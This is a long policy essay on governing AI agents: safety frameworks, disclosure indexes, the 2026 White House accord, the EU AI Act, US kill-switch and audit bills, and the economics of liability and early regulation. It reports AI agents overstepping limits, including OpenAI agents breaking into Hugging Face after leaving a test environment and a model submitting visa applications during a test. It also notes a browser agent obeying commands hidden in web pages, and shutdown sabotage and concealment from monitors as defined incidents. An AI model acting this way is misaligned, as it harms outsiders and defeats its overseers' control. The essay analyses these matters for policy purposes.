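At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, companies made a more specific promise: each would publish a frontier safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Twelve companies did so. When Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) reviewed the frameworks for the research organisation SaferAI in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, six other companies that had made the promise, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not published one.

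The review used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. It scored each framework from 0 to 100% on each criterion, giving more credit for wording such as "we will" than for "we may consider". Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere had the lowest, 8%, and the median was 18%.

Stelling and colleagues then calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best practice among the twelve on each criterion.

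| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with every best practice copied |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

At least one competitor had already adopted each practice behind the 54% figure, which largely answers the reasonable objection that a young industry shouldn't have to match nuclear power yet. The gap is widest in governance, even though older industries offer ready models. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero. Copying competitors would help much less with analysing risks, because no framework scored as much as 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept. Most relied on words like "severe" without giving a measurable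 condition.

The frameworks are especially weak on the danger most relevant to agents, which is that an AI system escapes its operators' control. Companies typically described research they hoped to do but few safeguards they would apply. They also scored between 0 and 10% on having a process for finding kinds of risk not already on their lists.

The exact ranking deserves less weight. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third with 24%. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while another rating project, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues marked only the wording of the frameworks, whereas AI Lab Watch also considered other evidence of a company's safety work.

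### How companies have changed their frameworks

Companies can change the safety frameworks they write for themselves. xAI's draft framework contained specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the final version of August 2025 left them out. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of hacking ability. xAI had also committed to sharing evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish such results.

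Other revisions have strengthened frameworks. In September 2025 Google DeepMind announced it had added harmful manipulation to the dangers it tests for. Stelling and colleagues found that it was then the only company to cover all four risk areas they looked for.

Frameworks should change as companies learn more, and a threshold that made sense in 2023 may be useless now. But companies often don't publish what they changed and why, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a change fixes a mistake or weakens a commitment. Several frameworks also measure a model's risk relative to what competitors have released. If one company lowers its standards, the others can lower theirs without breaking their commitments, which makes the free-rider problem worse.

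### What the makers of AI agents disclose

The White House and Seoul commitments mainly concern models, but an agent may behave dangerously even if its model did well in tests. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. It covers general-purpose agents that anyone could use without programming and that could take several steps on their own and change things on a computer.

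For 25 of the 30 agents, the developer had disclosed no results from its own safety tests. For 23, there was no information about outside testing. Only four agents had a system card (a published report on safety testing) that covered the agent as well as the model inside it. These were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Of the index's 240 safety entries, 135 were empty.

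The amount of safety information varied widely between developers. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety categories, while the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI had information in only one. Business agents had more gaps than chat agents. HubSpot, for example, hired a security firm to try to break into its agent platform but published neither the method nor the results. Developers of business agents also often left the choice of safeguards to the customer.

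Perplexity's Comet, an agent that operates a web browser, was among the most autonomous in the index. Once started, it ran without asking for approval. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation specific to Comet, and security researchers had shown that it could take commands from text hidden in a web page.

Agent makers adopted other standards much faster. Twenty of the 30 agents supported the Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting agents to tools, and only five lacked any documented compliance standard of the kind used to reassure business customers about security. But 21 had no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with an AI system. Six presented themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser, and only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests so that websites could verify their source.

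The pattern fits the argument about customers' incentives, though Staufer and colleagues did not test why some standards spread and others did not. Buyers want an agent that connects to their software and protects their data. When an agent identifies itself, the benefit goes mostly to people who don't pay for the agent, such as the owners of the websites it visits.

The index's compilers read public documents and tried some of the products, but they didn't run safety tests, so an empty entry may mean that a company tested its agent and kept the results private. They gave every company four weeks to correct its entries. Fewer than a quarter responded, and only four sent substantive comments.

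### High scores and actual safety

OpenAI came first in the White House study, was one point behind the leader in the Seoul study, and made two of the four agents that have their own system cards. Its agents nevertheless broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

The incident shows that a company can have some of the best safety documents in the industry and still miss a serious problem for weeks. The break-in happened during an internal test, while a system card describes a product. But one incident can't establish that OpenAI is less safe than its competitors, since companies that publish little may have had undiscovered failures.

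Disclosure scores can be too low if a company leaves out some of its precautions, or too high if it doesn't do what it describes. A company may also earn points for accurately describing a process that works badly. Stelling and colleagues point out that it could get a good mark for defining a danger threshold that is far too high, or for hiring an auditor who lacks expertise.

To learn whether high-scoring companies are safer, researchers would need to compare accident rates, adjusted for how much people use each company's agents. King and Lenox compared chemical plants using mandatory emissions reports. Researchers studying AI agents still rely largely on incidents that companies admit or outsiders notice.

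### NIST's work on standards for agents

The US government has mainly tried to help industry write its own standards for agents. NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. According to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the institute looks for gaps in existing standards and writes voluntary guidelines that industry can build on. It also develops security tests, partly so that consumers can compare products. If NIST published the results by product, buyers would not have to rely on how each company describes itself.

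NIST began the initiative by inviting comments on agent security until 9 March and on a paper about agents' identity and permissions until 2 April. It then planned meetings about what keeps particular industries from adopting AI. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* presents security largely as a way to build the confidence needed for wider adoption. This approach suits standards that help both sellers and buyers, such as a common way to identify an agent, but it is less likely to produce one that calls for keeping an agent off the market.

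In November 2026, US senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the White House to establish strong security standards for autonomous agents. They complained that the country lacked a national strategy for common security standards, LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. President Trump published it as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", although, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, explain, he uses that term for AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four points. Each company should have:

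1. internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and keep it from hacking into systems or entering them in unintended ways
2. an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them

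The first point is broader than a rule on testing before release because it covers training. On a natural reading, it would have applied to the agents OpenAI was testing in July. The other three deal with governance, where Stelling and colleagues found the widest gap between typical and best practice.

The White House announced no means of enforcing the agreement, according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball). Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and said the companies are "really going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). But none of its four points lets the companies inspect one another, as American nuclear operators do through INPO. The companies agreed only to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices (a later section covers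 the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI).

The accord has defenders outside the companies. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but says it leaves questions open. However, Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

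A New York Times report published on the day of the signing gave Pascal's doubts some support. According to Duball's summary of the report, OpenAI staff had raised security concerns months before the Hugging Face break-in, but the company ignored them while executives pushed for faster testing. An internal team would not have helped much if executives could overrule it in the same way.

The government has since put more pressure on the signatories. In October its new AI task force told companies to report and immediately fix any "rogue" behaviour by their products. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the order was prompted by an incident in which, according to a State Department spokesman, one of Anthropic's models submitted visa applications during a test. On 15 October the task force adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period for advising on how the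 government should handle AI. It also asked the president's science advisers for a report on risks, including the control of models (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*).

In early December the six companies accepted deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that by 31 December 2026 each must form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. LaCasse calls the companies' deadlines binding but says nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses one, and Stan describes the pledges as still voluntary.

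These dates are still an improvement on the 2023 commitments. Wang and colleagues recommended that every commitment state a precise goal and what evidence would show that a company had met it. Anyone can check in January whether Meta has hired an auditor, if Meta names the firm. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft signed the Dumfries House Principles in the same week, after talks convened by King Charles III. These principles, which include a promise to build AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design", are much harder to check.

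### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside evaluators work inside their companies and publish what they find. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, the research organisation that helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

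OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each examines an agreed set of topics and publishes independently. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

This access addresses the main weakness of disclosure scores, because an evaluator can compare what a company wrote with what it does. The right to publish also matters, because customers and regulators can't use a report that only the board sees. Control over the scope of the evaluation may matter even more than control over the text of the report. If OpenAI's agreement with an evaluator had covered only products for customers, the evaluator could have published everything it found and still missed the July tests.

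Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. METR has more freedom to publish than bank examiners, who generally keep their findings confidential. But bank examiners work for a public authority that can order a bank to change, and the bank can't choose or dismiss them. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators and could presumably end the arrangement.

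### From voluntary practice to law

Voluntary commitments have also given legislators existing practices to turn into requirements. Companies were already writing frontier safety frameworks when California passed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish one that also covers the models they use internally. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must likewise give the authorities a framework that meets set criteria. The measures in the Joint Commitment could also eventually become law, as its text acknowledges.

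However, a law that relies on companies' own promises can discourage them from promising much. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, so a developer that writes "we may consider a pause" takes less legal risk than one that writes "we will pause". Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. Stelling and colleagues scored the company's older, voluntary policy instead because they found it more comprehensive.

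## The argument for binding rules and the law that now applies

Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer, so before the break-in it could not have asked for better monitoring or taken its business elsewhere. Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026), which dozens of advocacy groups signed, says the incident also affected a customer account at another company, Modal Labs. Economists call this kind of harm an externality because it falls on people outside the transaction that causes it.

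The case for binding rules begins with these outsiders. Supporters also argue that the fear of lawsuits doesn't make firms careful enough, that the worst risks depend mainly on the least careful firm, and that only a law can bind an unwilling firm. The argument applies mostly to agents that can reach other people's accounts, websites or money. Some agents hardly affect outsiders. When Claude ran a vending machine at a loss, for example, the companies that had chosen to try it bore the loss.

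### When lawsuits are not enough

A company that had to pay for all the harm its agents caused would take every precaution that cost less than the harm it prevented, without officials telling it which ones to take. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the Harvard Law School economist Steven Shavell examined when liability fails to have this effect. He compared it with safety rules on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether victims will sue, and what each system costs to run.

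Liability has the advantage when firms know more than officials, as is broadly the case with agents, because it lets each firm act on what it knows. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, describe the US government's "dearth of technical expertise". The EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, had about 125 staff in late 2025, many of whom do other work. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the office pays $52,000 to $109,000 for senior technical posts. The UK's AI Security Institute pays $126,000 to $175,000, and METR pays its research engineers $200,000 to $340,000.

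An official who tried to specify how an agent should check its own commands would therefore probably get it wrong. But each firm sees only its own accidents, while an authority that receives reports from all of them can notice a failure that recurs. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the main task of regulation at this stage is to reduce uncertainty about the risks. For that, officials need access to information more than superior knowledge.

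Liability also works only if the injurer can pay. A firm can't lose more than it owns, so the threat of an enormous judgment has little effect on a small firm. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof (a later section gives the numbers). Agents may make this problem more common, because a company with ten employees can rent a capable model and run thousands of agents on it.

Victims must also know whom to sue. Suppose a precaution costs a firm $3 million and prevents $8 million of expected harm. If every victim sues and wins, the firm is $5 million better off taking the precaution. If victims recover only a quarter of their losses, the precaution saves the firm just $2 million in damages, so the firm is $1 million better off without it.

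Victims of harm caused by AI agents may well have a low chance of recovering damages. Hugging Face did not know at first whose model had attacked it, and most agents in the *2025 AI Agent Index* had no documented practice of identifying themselves. Even when a victim can identify the agent, several companies may share the responsibility. Rules requiring agents to carry an identifier and companies to keep logs could make liability more effective, because more victims could trace the harm and more firms would expect to pay for it.

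Courts cost money mainly when someone sues, whereas taxpayers fund a regulator and firms pay for compliance even if nothing goes wrong. This is a good reason to rely on liability for everyday uses of agents, such as booking a trip. It is a weaker reason for the most capable models, since Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten companies in the United States that develop them.

Shavell concluded that knowledge and administrative costs generally favour liability, that inability to pay and the chance of escaping a lawsuit favour rules, and that societies should usually combine the two. In a companion paper that year, he showed that a mandatory minimum standard can be lower when liability also applies, because the fear of lawsuits gives some firms a reason to exceed it. For agents, this suggests a modest set of binding duties for the few developers whose systems could do great damage, with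 liability as the main control on businesses that deploy agents in ordinary ways.

### The least careful firm

Suppose ten companies run agents that could cause a disaster affecting everyone. Nine of them each have a 0.1% chance of causing one in a given year, and the tenth has a 5% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster that year is 5.9%. Halving the risk at all nine careful companies lowers that only to 5.4%, while halving it at the careless one alone lowers it to 3.4%. Even a well-written voluntary standard would do little to reduce the overall risk if the nine careful companies adopted it and the tenth ignored it.

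Small, separate harms, such as mistaken refunds, are different. Their total is roughly the sum of what each company causes, so a large company that improves meaningfully reduces that total even if its rivals don't improve.

Some companies stay outside voluntary arrangements. Several had still not published their promised Seoul frameworks in 2025, and Meta has refused to sign the EU's code of practice, which 24 developers had signed by mid-2026. In its letter, Public Citizen objects that voluntary alliances "cannot compel participation". INPO included every US nuclear operator, but it had the backing of a regulator.

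Laws don't reach everyone either. Congress has little power over a developer in another country, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. A binding rule reduces the risk from the least careful firm only if the regulator can enforce it against that firm.

### What the EU AI Act requires of agents

Most agents count as AI systems under the EU's AI Act, but the Act's heavier duties depend on what an agent is for. An agent is high-risk if it serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, or if its provider intends it for one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. A general-purpose agent could be used in all eight. Under draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026, such an agent is high-risk unless its provider excludes those uses consistently in its instructions, contracts and terms of service.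 A disclaimer alone is not enough if the uses are feasible and foreseeable.

Once the postponed obligations apply, the provider of a high-risk agent must manage its risks continuously, make it accurate and robust, and design it so that a person can understand, override and stop it. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that these duties suit agents. Measuring accuracy requires a correct answer, and many tasks people give agents have none. Under the Act, a stop button should halt a system in a safe state, but an agent that has already sent money or deleted files may have no safe state to return to.

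The provider and deployer may also be able to comply with the oversight rules without making anyone safer. The provider must either build oversight measures into the agent or specify measures for the deployer to take. The deployer must appoint a competent person and monitor the agent according to the provider's instructions, but the Act doesn't clearly require it to carry out the more demanding measures. Opponents of regulation often warn that compliance can replace safety, and this gap is a good example.

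A deployer that uses a general-purpose agent for a high-risk purpose legally becomes the provider. A June 2026 amendment requires the original provider to give the deployer documents, information about known failure modes and access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that no one should adapt the system for high-risk uses.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties, regardless of how the resulting agents are used. The code of practice sets out these duties in detail. Signatories must assess four dangers in every case: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must test a model with the tools an agent would have, and leave a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The code contains much less about controlling an agent once it is running. It lists safeguards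 such as agent identification and incident monitoring, but doesn't require any of them.

Breaches of either set of duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Authorities can also inspect premises without notice and order a provider to withdraw a system. Individuals can't sue under the Act itself, though they may be able to use other EU laws.

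Industry supplies much of the detail of the rules. A joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is writing the technical standards for high-risk systems, and its members come largely from companies. Universities and civil society groups may take part, but many lack the resources. The accuracy standard will cover how to measure accuracy but will not set a minimum that an agent must meet before it goes on sale. Providers mostly assess their own compliance, including whether their system is high-risk. That judgment is difficult even when made in good faith. When experts tried to classify 106 uses of AI, they could not settle nearly 40% of them.

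George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that established firms often seek regulation because it keeps rivals out. Critics of the EU code described a different kind of capture, saying that several large American developers had privileged access late in the drafting and used it to weaken the text. Oueslati, who co-wrote *Regulating AI Agents*, also co-wrote a 2025 article making this complaint. Exemptions for small firms can address the first problem, and more independent drafters can address the second. Neither problem is a reason to prefer self-regulation, under which the industry writes the whole text.

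### State laws in the United States

California, New York and Illinois regulate the developers of the most capable models. Their laws cover agents by requiring developers to plan for certain dangers, which in California include a model that carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evades its developer's control. The laws don't govern a travel company or law firm that deploys an agent. Ordinary contract, consumer and negligence law covers the agent's mistakes.

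California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Only the state's attorney general can seek fines for violations.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows California's law closely but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. The legislature first passed a version that would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law dropped this ban, so developers must explain their precautions but do not need anyone to agree that they are sufficient.

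Illinois went further by requiring independent audits. California enacted two laws on outside checks in September 2026 (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). SB 813 requires a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess new frontier models by January 2028, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors by January 2029. Neither law requires developers to be able to shut down a model, a requirement in a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

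### Shutdown powers and audits in Congress

Members of the House of Representatives introduced two bills on 23 July 2026, soon after the Hugging Face break-in became public.

| Measure | Who must comply | Maximum civil penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Developers above 10^26 operations; main duties above $500 million in revenue | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
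| RAISE Act (New York) | Much the same developers | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| AI Kill Switch Act (federal) | Companies that offer others a system costing over $100 million in computing and earn at least $500 million from it | $2 million a day; $20 million a day for defying an emergency order | In committee |
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Developers above 10^26 operations, with more duties for larger ones | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order | In committee |

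The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover agents, because its definition of an AI system includes any tool that uses AI to operate autonomously. The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days from enactment to require that companies be able to stop a model from running, cut off particular users and shut the whole system down. The department's voluntary standards on how to do this would not be due until 90 days after that.

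After an incident, the department could order a company to use these powers. Incidents include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or costs at least $100 million, as well as sabotage of a shutdown instruction and concealment from a monitor. An order might therefore come before anyone is hurt. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would fail.

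The bill might not have applied to the break-in that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) points out that the bill covers only systems a company offers to others, while the attack involved an unreleased model. The bill also excludes events during structured testing, but OpenAI could not be sure of qualifying for that exclusion. The bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", which the agents had left, and it doesn't define the "other structured testing" that the exclusion also covers.

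The FRONTIER Act is mainly about outside checks, by auditors whom the Department of Commerce would accredit, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers:

- Every developer above 10^26 operations must publish a report with each new model and report serious incidents.
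- A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also follow a published safety framework and pay for an annual audit.
- A developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending must also retain a licensed verifier with access to its unredacted records at any time.

The verifier would judge whether the company has reduced risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This goes beyond checking that a company follows its own plan, but it depends on an estimate of benefits that the company will have a strong incentive to overstate. The summary also lists loss of control as a reportable incident even if no one is injured, so the July break-in would probably have counted.

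The tiers respond to the objection that fixed costs weigh most heavily on small developers. If audits, lawyers and paperwork cost any developer $5 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $5 billion and 10% for one that earns $50 million. Without exemptions, rules like these could push small developers out of the market. A start-up that publishes a model's weights would not face the FRONTIER Act's audits, and the AI Kill Switch Act exempts systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. Shutdown duties are also hard to apply to open-weight models, since the developer can't switch off copies that other people run on their own machines.

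Exempting small developers means accepting that one of them might build something dangerous. Thresholds based on computing power can also miss capable models from large companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite o1-mini, a small model OpenAI released in 2024. It outperformed many larger models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10^26 operations in the bill that California's governor vetoed that year. They would regulate companies according to their total spending on AI, as the FRONTIER Act's upper tiers do. This would cover small models from big developers but still miss a small company that builds a harmful agent on someone else's model.

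*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises the bill for giving little substance to the office that would implement it. States worry instead that the bill, as introduced, would bar them from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers. Trahan's summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. According to a second summary, which Trahan published in November, the bill would keep state laws that protect the public more and displace only weaker ones. The text of the bill has not yet changed to match.

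Both bills will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. Ted Lieu, the Democrat who introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with the Republican Nathaniel Moran, wants a vote before then. He joins the leadership of the new Democratic majority in January and is drafting another bill on testing, audits and disclosure. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported three Senate proposals in September, including one from Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence, and found no timetable for a vote on any of them.

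### Rules that are voluntary in name

The US government has already forced a company to withdraw AI models without relying on any of these bills. In June 2026, the Department of Commerce used export controls, which normally restrict sales abroad, to take two of Anthropic's models offline. That same week, an executive order disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) treats the result as a licensing system in practice.

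A company in this system can't easily find out what the government expects. In August the White House shared an outline of its voluntary framework with a few technology companies but not the public, LaCasse reports. More than two dozen advocates from the left and right asked for its release, and one group sued for it. According to *OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action* (2026), the restrictions also caused trouble abroad, where American diplomats had instructions to counter talk of a US "kill switch" over technology.

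Binding rules would limit the government as well as the companies. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could restrict a model only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. The company could demand a hearing where the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. The bill makes this the only way for a federal official to restrict a model on those grounds. An administration could still try to use export controls for a different stated reason, but it would have to defend that reason.

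### How a voluntary standard becomes a legal duty

In March 1928 two tugs, one of them the T.J. Hooper, were towing coal barges up the American east coast when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their captains missed forecasts that would have led them to put into port. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) a federal appeals court still held the tugs' owner liable. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may lag in adopting new and available devices, and that courts must in the end decide what precautions are required.

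Under negligence law, a firm pays for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care, and courts look at industry practice when they decide what is reasonable. A firm that falls below common practice usually has difficulty defending itself, but since the Hooper decision, a firm that follows it may still lose if a better precaution was cheap and available.

A voluntary standard for agents can gain legal force in the same way. If most businesses require a person's approval before an agent deletes records, a business that skips this step and destroys a client's data will struggle to show that it acted reasonably. Even if few businesses require approval, a court can still consider how burdensome it would have been. NIST's guidelines and the Joint Commitment of September 2026 could serve as evidence of what a careful company does. Because a company's own rules can also be evidence, it has another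 reason to keep them vague.

This process needs no legislature, and it adapts to new technology case by case. But it depends on a victim who can identify the responsible company and afford to sue it. American courts also often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, which are among the most likely results of an agent's mistake. The tug owner lost his appeal more than four years after the storm, which is a very long time in the development of AI agents.

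### Who supports binding rules

On 15 July 2026, the day before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI's head of global affairs called for the critical decisions about AI to be made by democratic governments, "not solely by frontier labs". In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) supports required audits, incident reports, security standards and protection for whistleblowers, with the federal government leading the testing of the most advanced models. In September OpenAI lobbied Congress for mandatory national requirements and said it would back global standards even if they slowed its models' progress.

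OpenAI has commercial reasons to take this position. The duties on Lehane's list resemble what the three state laws already require, so a federal version would add little to the company's costs. Lehane also urges states not to go much beyond those duties, arguing that a patchwork of laws would divert money from safety, particularly at small companies. These commercial reasons do not make OpenAI's support insincere, since a company that suffers when a rival has an accident has good reason to want a law that binds the rival.

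The White House prefers voluntary arrangements. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 aimed at restricting state laws, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described him in September as still opposed to regulation. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) expects any bill from the new Congress to face a possible veto and hopes this will lead to lighter rules.

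Meta and Nvidia both signed the Joint Commitment but have resisted some binding rules. Meta rejected the EU code in July 2025, saying it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in December 2025 that state-by-state regulation would bring the industry to a halt and that a single federal rule would be wiser. OpenAI makes a similar argument. Nvidia earns its money by selling chips to developers, so any rule that slowed the training of new models would reduce its sales.

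## Early rules or waiting for evidence

Companies and governments can each set a standard too early or too late. OpenAI adopted its 30-minute pause rule only after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, while the European Commission proposed the AI Act before agents were in wide use. So deciding whether to act early or wait does not by itself settle whether governments or companies should set the standard.

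### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can change a technology cheaply while it is new, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies have invested in it, customers depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

One example is a requirement that agents carry identifiers that would let an investigator trace them to their owners. A government could have required these with little disruption when few businesses used agents, but nobody knew then what information investigators would need. Incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in have made that clearer, but many businesses have now connected agents to their accounts and software, and a new identifier could mean reworking those connections.

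EU lawmakers faced both sides of the dilemma with the AI Act. During the negotiations, the Parliament and the Council added a chapter on general-purpose models, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). They could do this fairly easily because the law was still a draft. Agents came into wide use too late to be given a similar chapter, which is one reason the Act fits them poorly.

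Collingridge recommended decisions that people can correct easily if they turn out to be wrong, because he did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem. Winter and Bullock apply a similar idea to AI in *Radical Optionality*, arguing that governments should keep as many options open as they can. They favour building governments' capacity to oversee AI now, whether one is optimistic or pessimistic about the technology. Hiring experts is easier to reverse than banning a product, and the experts would help governments decide whether a ban is necessary.

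### What waiting is worth

A regulator who waits may learn that a rule is unnecessary and avoid its cost. Economists call this the option value of waiting. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, shows that uncertainty is a reason to delay a choice that can't be undone. In its example, the owner of a natural area can preserve it now and build on it later, but can't build now and restore it later.

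Businesses usually keep installing agents while a rule is delayed. If the possible harm is a run of mistaken refunds, a regulator can wait and have the companies repay the money. If agents might publish millions of medical records, a regulator who waits may lose the chance to prevent this, and nobody can make the records private again. But a rule can also be hard to reverse, for instance when an industry of auditors and consultants grows up around it.

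Suppose a rule on agents reduces benefits by 10 units a year. Without the rule, agents cause 100 units of harm a year if they are dangerous and none if they are harmless. After one year, everyone will know which is true.

Let p be the chance that agents are dangerous. Waiting leads to an expected loss of 100p in the first year, while acting now leads to a loss of 10. If the rule expires automatically when agents prove harmless, the two choices have the same result from the second year on. Acting now is therefore better if the chance of danger is above 10%.

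Now suppose the rule stays in force for five years even if agents prove harmless. Acting early still costs 10 if they are dangerous, because the rule would have been necessary from the second year anyway, but it costs 50 if they are harmless. The expected cost is 10p + 50(1 − p), which is less than the expected cost of waiting, 100p, only when p is above about 36%. A regulator who puts the chance of danger at 20% should therefore act now if the rule will expire and wait if it won't.

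Irreversible harm lowers both thresholds. The second row of the table assumes that one unregulated year does damage that lasts five years and costs 500 in total.

| Cost of one unregulated year if agents are dangerous | Threshold if the rule expires when agents prove harmless | Threshold if the rule lasts five years regardless |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 36% |
| 500 | 2% | 9% |

People who oppose early rules often fear that a rule will stay in force after it stops being useful. An expiry clause, which ends the rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it, may meet much of this concern without delaying the rule. A review clause gives less protection because it only obliges someone to reconsider the rule, which stays in force if nobody acts.

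An expiry clause carries the opposite risk, that a deadlocked legislature will let a necessary rule lapse. Suppose that, if agents are dangerous, there is an even chance of the rule lapsing for one year. A lapse would raise that year's cost from 10 to 100, so the expected loss is 45. If agents are harmless, the clause saves 40 compared with the five-year rule. The clause is therefore worth having only if the chance that agents are dangerous is below about 47%, or below about 14% if an unregulated year costs 500. For severe and permanent harms, a review clause may be the better choice even when the danger is fairly unlikely.

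The example also assumes that legislators will learn the truth after a year without any effort to collect evidence. In practice, an early rule should require companies to report incidents and test results. Otherwise, legislators may know no more when the rule expires than they did at the start.

### The learning period for spaceflight

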